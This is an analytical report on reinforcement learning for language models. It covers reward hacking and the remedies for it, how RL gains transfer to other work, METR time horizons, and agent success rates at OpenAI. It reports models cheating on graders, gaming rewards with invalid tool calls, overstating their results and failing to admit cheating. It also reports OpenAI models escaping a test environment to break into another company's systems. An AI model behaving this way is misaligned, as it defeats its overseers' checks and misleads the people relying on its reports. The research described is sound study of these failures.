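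Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that keeping a model within its authorised scope trades off against avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up when it meets an obstacle. Training that rewards finished tasks would push a model towards exceeding its scope and away from giving up. Nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause.

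In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some of its RL training for two weeks, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned RL runs were still on hold.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

Better graders and tighter environments have the clearest results. Thaman restricted the models' access to files, made the checks stricter, varied intermediate results at random and verified each step. Together these changes cut the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that directs coding agents to look for ways of scoring without doing the task. The program found 219 flaws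 in 10 tests of AI agents. On four of the tests, repairs reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%.

Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, so somebody has to keep repeating this work. Making the grader stricter can also backfire. When Prime Intellect's researchers banned the letter "v", which appears in "silver", the model adopted that word more readily because the ban made the legitimate requirements harder to meet.

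Using several graders helps only if they miss different cases of cheating. If a model judge misses 10% of cheating and a set of hidden tests misses 20%, the two together miss 2% when their errors are independent, but up to 10% when they are not. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge, hidden tests and a check for edited test files on programming problems. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

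People can catch what automatic graders miss. AISI's staff read the records of every capability test before publishing its results, because models don't reliably report their own cheating. When asked, the models admitted it inconsistently and described it as wrong less than half the time. But reading every attempt is impractical during training. At one minute each, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would take 88,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

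Reading a sample takes less work but misses rare behaviour that training can later amplify. Another of Prime Intellect's experiments rewarded the word "Tuesday", which appeared in 0.16% of the model's stories about an ancient forest before training. A reviewer who read 100 of those stories would have had a 15% chance of seeing the word at least once. After 100 training steps, the word appeared in nearly half of the model's stories.

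Developers also train models on stated principles, such as reporting failures honestly and leaving tests alone. The evidence that this works is indirect. Thaman found the lowest rates in models whose RL was one part of broader training for safety and helpfulness, and *Coding or Cheating?* reports that recent Claude models no longer show the hacking that users had found in earlier ones. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the principles from that of the rest of the training.

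Stating the principle only in the prompt is less effective. When Roth and colleagues forbade hacking, it became less frequent but did not stop. In Prime Intellect's small models, an instruction not to write about metals made "silver" take over sooner, perhaps because the instruction introduced the subject.

Another approach is to act on the model's internal state. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity in three models that grows stronger as failures accumulate and before the model cheats on hard or impossible programming tasks. Weakening the pattern by a moderate amount reduced cheating in one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, but weakening it further made the model misread failed tests as passes.

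All these remedies slow the automation of work specified by its goal. Repairing graders takes time from experts who are already scarce in the market for training tasks. Model judges and repeated tests use computing power, and Thaman paid $5 to $50 for each test run, or $5,000 to $50,000 per thousand runs. The delay can also come after a developer has paid for the training, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

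This also creates work for users. A thirty-second check of an expense claim saves money only if it catches the errors, and a system that has learned to satisfy checks makes errors that look like successes. The company must then examine how the system reached its result, which takes longer and costs more. AISI reports that this extra verification already delays its evaluations, and that in the worst case cheating can invalidate a result.

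## Does what a model learns by reinforcement carry over to work it was not trained on?

The break-even calculation for expense claims assumed that a system trained on a copy of one company's software would also work on other companies' software. Developers make the same assumption when they train a model in a few thousand environments and sell it to millions of workplaces. Whether it holds depends on transfer, which is how training on one kind of task affects performance on another.

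Researchers disagree about what a language model learns from RL that could carry over to other work. Some think it learns new abilities, as AlphaZero learned chess through practice games, starting from random play. Others think RL makes a model use abilities it already had more often, which Kambhampati described in DeepSeek's models as a change of ranking. If the second view is right, more RL will not help with work that the base model never gets right. Training for one job could even make the model worse at a second by making it less likely to use the methods the second job needs.

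### Counting what a model can solve at all

One way to test these views is to give a model many attempts at each problem and measure the share of problems it solves at least once. Researchers call this share Pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, or coverage when k is large.

RL can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 45%. But in 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only A.

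Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

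Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. Of the 25 problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts they were given, so imitating a stronger model could add something that RL had not.

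### Why coverage falls, and whether it must

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success, since even a 2% success rate gives a 99.4% chance of at least one. Further practice on that problem cannot raise coverage, but it narrows the range of solutions the model produces.

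In one experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the same problems raised accuracy on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had never solved, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Training on such problems requires a learning rule that, unlike GRPO, can learn from a group of attempts that all failed.

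Other researchers think the remedy is more training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged RL let a model reach new kinds of solution. The paper explains the conflict by dividing training into two stages. At first, the model repeats good options that it already chooses often, while a better option appears too rarely to be reinforced. Once the model chooses the familiar options almost every time, their probabilities can barely rise further. If the better option then appears and scores higher, training shifts towards it.

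This account comes from a simplified analysis and a toy example, and Chen and colleagues' extra training had the opposite effect. By the end of their run, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts had risen from 16.0% to 64.3%. Longer training may therefore help only if it keeps supplying problems the model has not yet mastered.

### Changing the rules, then changing the subject

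In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested models under rules that differed from those used in training. They trained a model to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10, then tested it with these cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while training by imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In a street-navigation task, they trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with imitation.

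The new rules were close to the old ones, and the prompt stated them. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a larger change in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by RL from the correct answers, and another by imitating a larger model's solutions. RL raised the score on programming problems from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On following exact instructions, the model scored 69.2% before the mathematics training, 70.0% after RL and 42.3% after imitation.

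### Gains on some tests, losses on others

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated this comparison with more models and tests. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, using the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model made about 1.6 million attempts. They trained separate copies to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

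| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: RL | Qwen: imitation | Gemma: before | Gemma: RL | Gemma: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
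| ToolUse (calling software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

Imitation improved the models' competition mathematics the most, but it also did the most damage to their performance on other tasks. Where models trained this way scored zero on HaluEval, a test with yes-or-no answers, they had probably stopped answering in the required form. RL did less damage, but its effects outside mathematics were hard to predict. Training on the same problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at calling software, and had the opposite effects on Gemma.

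Qwen's ability to follow instructions also fell. It had not fallen in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, who used the same base model and the same source of problems, so the result must also depend on details of the training or testing. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its programming scores further, but its score for following instructions fell to 56.7% and its score for calling software fell to 20.6%.

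An example from Cheng and colleagues shows how a model can get worse after RL. Asked for facts about axolotls, the base model made one correct software call and stopped. After RL, it made the same call, then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. An expense-claims system that repeated calls in this way might pay the same claim twice.

Cheng and colleagues also measured success within 1 attempt and within 1,024 attempts. BoxNet is a puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

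| Test and model | Within 1 attempt (%) | Within 1,024 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34 → 51 |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16 → 30 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |

Coverage rose on BoxNet, where the base models had rarely succeeded. The AIME results are much weaker evidence in either direction. Each contest has only 30 questions, and Qwen's coverage fell by two questions in one year and rose by two in the other. Three of those four questions had only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a question would get no correct answers in 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time.

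Some changes on single problems are far too large to be chance. Gemma solved one BoxNet puzzle in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 afterwards. Qwen got worse just as clearly on a programming problem that required a method fast enough to handle 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after training on mathematics and programming together, every program it wrote was too slow.

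### A preference for certain methods

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods that Qwen used before and after RL on mathematics. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions, and a language model grouped the answers by method. Simplifying an equation and checking every possible case, for example, counted as different methods. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it.

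However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may be missing only by chance, because a method that the base model uses in 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues then proved a theorem about how such preferences spread. Their simplified model first chooses a strategy z for a task x and then carries it out. Let M(x) be the set of strategies that can work on the task. For a new task x′, each strategy receives support from the training tasks x₁ to xₙ:

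support(z) = Σ c(x′, xᵢ) · [z works on xᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the strategy works on training task i and 0 if it doesn't. The number c(x′, xᵢ) measures how similarly the model represents the new task and the training task. Let S be the set of strategies with the greatest support. If training runs to its limit, with almost no penalty for moving away from the base model, the probability of choosing a workable strategy on the new task becomes

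P(workable) = π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Here π₀ gives the base model's probabilities on the new task, and S ∩ M contains the workable strategies that training favours. Training thus removes every strategy outside S and scales up the probabilities of the rest in their old proportions.

Suppose an expense claim lacks the hotel bill. The base model calculates the missing amount from other figures 60% of the time, looks it up in the company's records 30% of the time, and asks the employee 10% of the time. Calculation can't work here, so the model chooses a workable strategy 40% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts would almost always use one.

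Suppose the developer trains the model on ten tasks, each with c = 0.5. Calculation works on all ten, looking up records works on six, and asking works on none, so their support is 5, 3 and 0. S contains only calculation, so the probability of a workable strategy is 0 / 0.6 = 0, and further attempts don't help. If the developer adds six tasks with c = 0.5 that can only be solved by looking up records, support for looking up records rises to 6 while calculation stays at 5. S then contains only looking up records, and the probability is 0.3 / 0.3 = 100%.

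The theorem also explains why imitation does more damage. RL supports every strategy that works on a training task, whereas imitation supports only those the teacher used.

### What the theorem and the small models can show

The jump from 0% to 100% in the example assumes that training continues forever. Real training stops when preferences have shifted only part of the way. The theorem also assumes that the model's internal representation of tasks stays fixed and that the representations of the training tasks are independent of one another.

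The theorem's most important assumption is a fixed list of strategies, each with some probability from the start. Under this assumption RL cannot create a strategy, so the theorem cannot decide between the two views. It does show that wider coverage is not proof of a new ability, because RL can also widen coverage by making a rare strategy common. Cheng and colleagues used the theorem to interpret results they already had, not to forecast which tests would improve.

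All the models in these experiments were small. R1-Zero was roughly fifty times as large as the models that Cheng and colleagues trained, and made more than three times as many attempts in training. A larger base model may have more strategies to draw on, and leading developers train on many kinds of work at once, so fewer tasks are entirely unlike the training. The experiments show that RL can remove a method that a task needs, and that a better score on the training subject does not guarantee gains elsewhere. Measuring how often this happens in the largest models would require testing those models.

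### Forecasting scores outside the training subject

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a developer could predict the effect of further training. They fitted two curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing. In both formulas, C is the computing used and R₀ is the base model's score:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

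R = R₀ + b · log(C / C_ref)

The first curve levels off at a ceiling A. B sets its steepness, and C_mid is its halfway point. The second curve rises by the same number of points each time the computing doubles, without limit, and C_ref is the amount of computing at which it starts to rise above R₀. For the version trained on mathematics and programming, b, which sets the slope of the second curve, was 9.52 points on AIME 2024, or about 6.6 points per doubling.

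The curves were nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so a good fit to those steps could not show which curve would hold later. During the extra training, the version trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the steady rise, while the version trained on both subjects flattened out. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all the tests, but less so for programming and planning. Earlier forecasts by Khatri and colleagues covered only new problems of the kind used in training. A developer can therefore predict the effect of further training more reliably for the kind of work the model trained on than for other work.

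### Learning from real use

Another response to poor transfer is to train a system on the work it will do. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of AI agents to learn mostly from their own experience. They argue that progress driven only by learning from human data is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) describes the agents they propose as acting in the world, observing the results and improving throughout their lifetimes.

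Training a model on real use removes the differences between its training environment and the workplace. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor, which makes programming software, says models can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then try tricks to earn more reward.

Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. They collect billions of tokens from users' sessions and turn users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. They then update the model, test it for serious regressions and release it, in a cycle that takes about five hours.

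In a comparison between versions given to different users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the company did not publish the underlying rates. The gains come from the same product and kind of work as the training, so they show that a model can improve at its current job but are little evidence of whether it would get better at other work.

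Live training also gave Composer new ways to exploit the reward. The training program originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool request, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting these attempts as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. The expense-claims system, by contrast, stopped asking questions when it lost points for each e-mail.

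Few companies could copy this method, because the rewards are noisy and each update needs a lot of data. Cursor has billions of tokens for each cycle, whereas the company in the earlier example has only 50,000 claims. Feedback will also become rarer as tasks get longer, although Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer because users will judge finished work. For expense claims, the user's reaction could be a poor reward even if feedback were frequent, since an employee is likely to be happiest when the system pays the claim in full, whether or not it is valid.

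## How much of the success on tests holds up in real work?

Cursor can see from its own users whether its model works, but most buyers of AI agents have to rely on test scores. The tests resemble the environments in which the models trained, with a clear instruction, a self-contained problem and a program that scores the result. A high score may therefore overstate how well an agent will handle a vague request from a colleague. OpenAI and Google have recently published figures on the work their own staff give to agents, which can be compared with the best-known test.

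### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's time horizon measures an agent's ability by task length, in human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on a set of tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would make it two and a half.

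An agent then receives the same instructions and makes six independent attempts at each task. Because agents sometimes cheat, METR searches the records for reward hacking, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore the suspicious attempts. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which for each agent has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes, and log is the natural logarithm. The number α reflects the agent's general ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At p = 80% the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (α − 1.39)/β.

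With α at 4.2 and β at 0.6, for example, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes and the 80% horizon is 26 minutes. The same agent would succeed on about 24% of eight-hour tasks. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a great deal, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent may also succeed reliably on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail reliably on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises the share of tasks solved at least once from 50% to about 58%. That share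 would reach 75% if it had an even chance on every task. A user gains more from learning which tasks the agent reliably completes than from trying again.

### The trend and the weakness of its upper end

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon was doubling around every seven months. As of November 2026 it doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

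The choice of tasks affects this rate. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

The measurements become very uncertain at the top of the range. The curve can locate a horizon only if the agent fails many tasks, and few tasks in the collection were still hard enough for the best agents to fail. As Lee points out, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR now marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable when measured with that collection. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

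*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to see how much errors in the human times matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that stretches all the human times equally stretches all the horizons by the same factor, so the growth between models stays the same. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the growth rate too.

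METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do any professional's day of work. Its human testers start with no knowledge of the project, so, like new hires or freelancers, they take longer than someone who knows the code. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields. They are also cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

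Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from the differences between test tasks and real work that METR's time horizons give almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. METR's own paper lists some of these differences, including that its tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with and rarely involve a limited resource. These are good reasons not to convert a horizon directly into jobs, but they do not make the trend meaningless. Agents have gone from completing 4-minute programming tasks to completing ones that take hours, and the question is how much of that gain carries over to real work.

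### A scale with an easy stretch

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems by letting the data choose the shape:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI. It is the same for every system and can never fall as time increases, but its slope can vary. The estimated function was close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumed, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people 3 minutes were about as hard for the AI systems as tasks that took people 30.

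A small gain in ability can therefore raise a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain. Much of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 was in the easier range below 30 minutes.

To check their curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest part.

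They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability α directly, on a suitable scale, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where minutes are a misleading unit for it. The longest tasks take 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the scale has another flat stretch or a steep one beyond that, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon could be easy or very hard.

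### What agents do with real requests

OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever they need done that day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and its November update estimate how often the agents succeed. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

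Results varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same study, reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication and analysis are broad categories, and some of the others are much narrower.

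| Kind of work | Success without help (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Communication | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25 |

The 29% rate for environments affects the cost of automating other work, because people at specialist companies now build many environments by hand. A low rate matters less to a developer like DeepSeek, which generates thousands of training tasks and can discard the bad ones, than to a researcher who needs one particular environment to work.

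The behavior of people at OpenAI gives these figures some support. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, which fits the 72% figure for technical questions.

### How OpenAI estimated success

Most of these requests have no test program. In the September study, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify past sessions by outcome and by the time a person would have needed. The study left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can push the result either way. If 30 sessions in 100 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%.

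The classifier may also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. The September figures also include successes that needed human help, since people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that changes in what researchers delegate can also distort the trend. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve code for running models, and that these are the only requests. If monitoring grows from a fifth of requests in March to three fifths in October, the overall success rate rises from about 36% (0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25) to about 57%, although the agents have not improved at either kind of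 task.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Researchers who trust a better agent may give it harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides part of the improvement. OpenAI's September data show researchers delegating more complex work over time. Estimating the trend with a fixed mix of tasks would remove only part of this bias, because requests can also get harder within a single kind of work.

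Researchers find agents worth using even at these success rates. Infobae reports that median use in October was $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's people for three months to keep the best agents, according to iXBT. The staff have an interest in the product, and the trade was hypothetical, so the exact percentage means little.

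By the earlier formula for expense claims, an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be useful. For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, delegation is worthwhile as long as running the agent and checking its work cost less than about 83 minutes of a researcher's time. A researcher who can check the work in 20 minutes saves about an hour per task on average, before the cost of running the agent. If checking takes 90 minutes, delegation loses time.

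### Goals with no known route

Most of OpenAI's requests and all of METR's original tasks had a known kind of solution. Goals that require something new are more demanding, but they may still be easy to score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. The time is easy to measure, but nobody knows in advance which ideas will shorten it. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut it from about 45 minutes to under two.

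METR used this contest to define an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models started from a version that volunteers had improved dozens of times, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

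The best of these agents were cheaper than people on a small budget but not on a larger one. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, partly because most of the volunteers' time went into ideas that failed. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project but that many were unoriginal.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) set a harder goal of the same type. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in writing. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their results are hard to interpret because the models already knew of the method. In a July study, *Can AI agents conduct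 open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Some goals are hard to score as well as hard to reach. METR's November 2026 update to its time-horizon test, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

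Models are improving at judgement tasks too. METR now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades can't be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

One explanation is that developers train models hardest on tasks they can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks that are hard to check. This can't be the whole explanation, since the speedrun and the search for a training method both had a numerical score. Agents also struggled on those two tasks because each experiment is expensive and few ideas succeed, so they get little feedback to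 learn from as they work.

People still supply most of the ideas at OpenAI. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers on the first stage of training developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had an idea that began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

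### Beyond software

Almost all of this evidence comes from programming and AI research, where agents have had the most training. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. An agent that can complete ten-hour programming tasks may be able to complete only tasks of a few minutes in some other job.

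In some fields, human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty. A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this link was weak for understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found it weak across a broad range of labour-market tasks. Expense claims could easily be another case. A clerk may spend an hour adding up 60 clear receipts, which is trivial for a machine, and two minutes deciding whether a dinner was really a business meeting, which a machine may be unable to do.

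Work outside a test also changes while people are doing it. Lee notes that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, that goals evolve, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards on whether the result is good. Halluminate's acquisition tasks, whose terms change, imitate only part of this.

### The dispute over the gap

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate what agents can do, and that the gap is growing. He relies on the November data from OpenAI and a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind released with Gemini 4 Argon. By his reading, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reports because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents'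 tools.

Naam estimates benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among the models that METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending that rule to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their workplace figures. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

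Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, while the time for a workplace task is an estimate of what a skilled worker would need. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If experts were ten times as fast, the remaining gaps would be factors of about 3 and 4, which the benchmark trend covers in six or seven months. If experts were only three times as fast, most of the gap would remain.

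The tasks and the scoring differ as well. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a solution, while some real requests have neither. A program scores METR's tasks, and a model classified OpenAI's. The benchmark figures are also partly extrapolations, because METR could not measure the newest models reliably with its old tasks. According to Naam, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. A benchmark horizon of nine hours still does not mean nine hours of unattended office work, but the "33 times" figure reflects differences in definition as well as real shortcomings of the agents.

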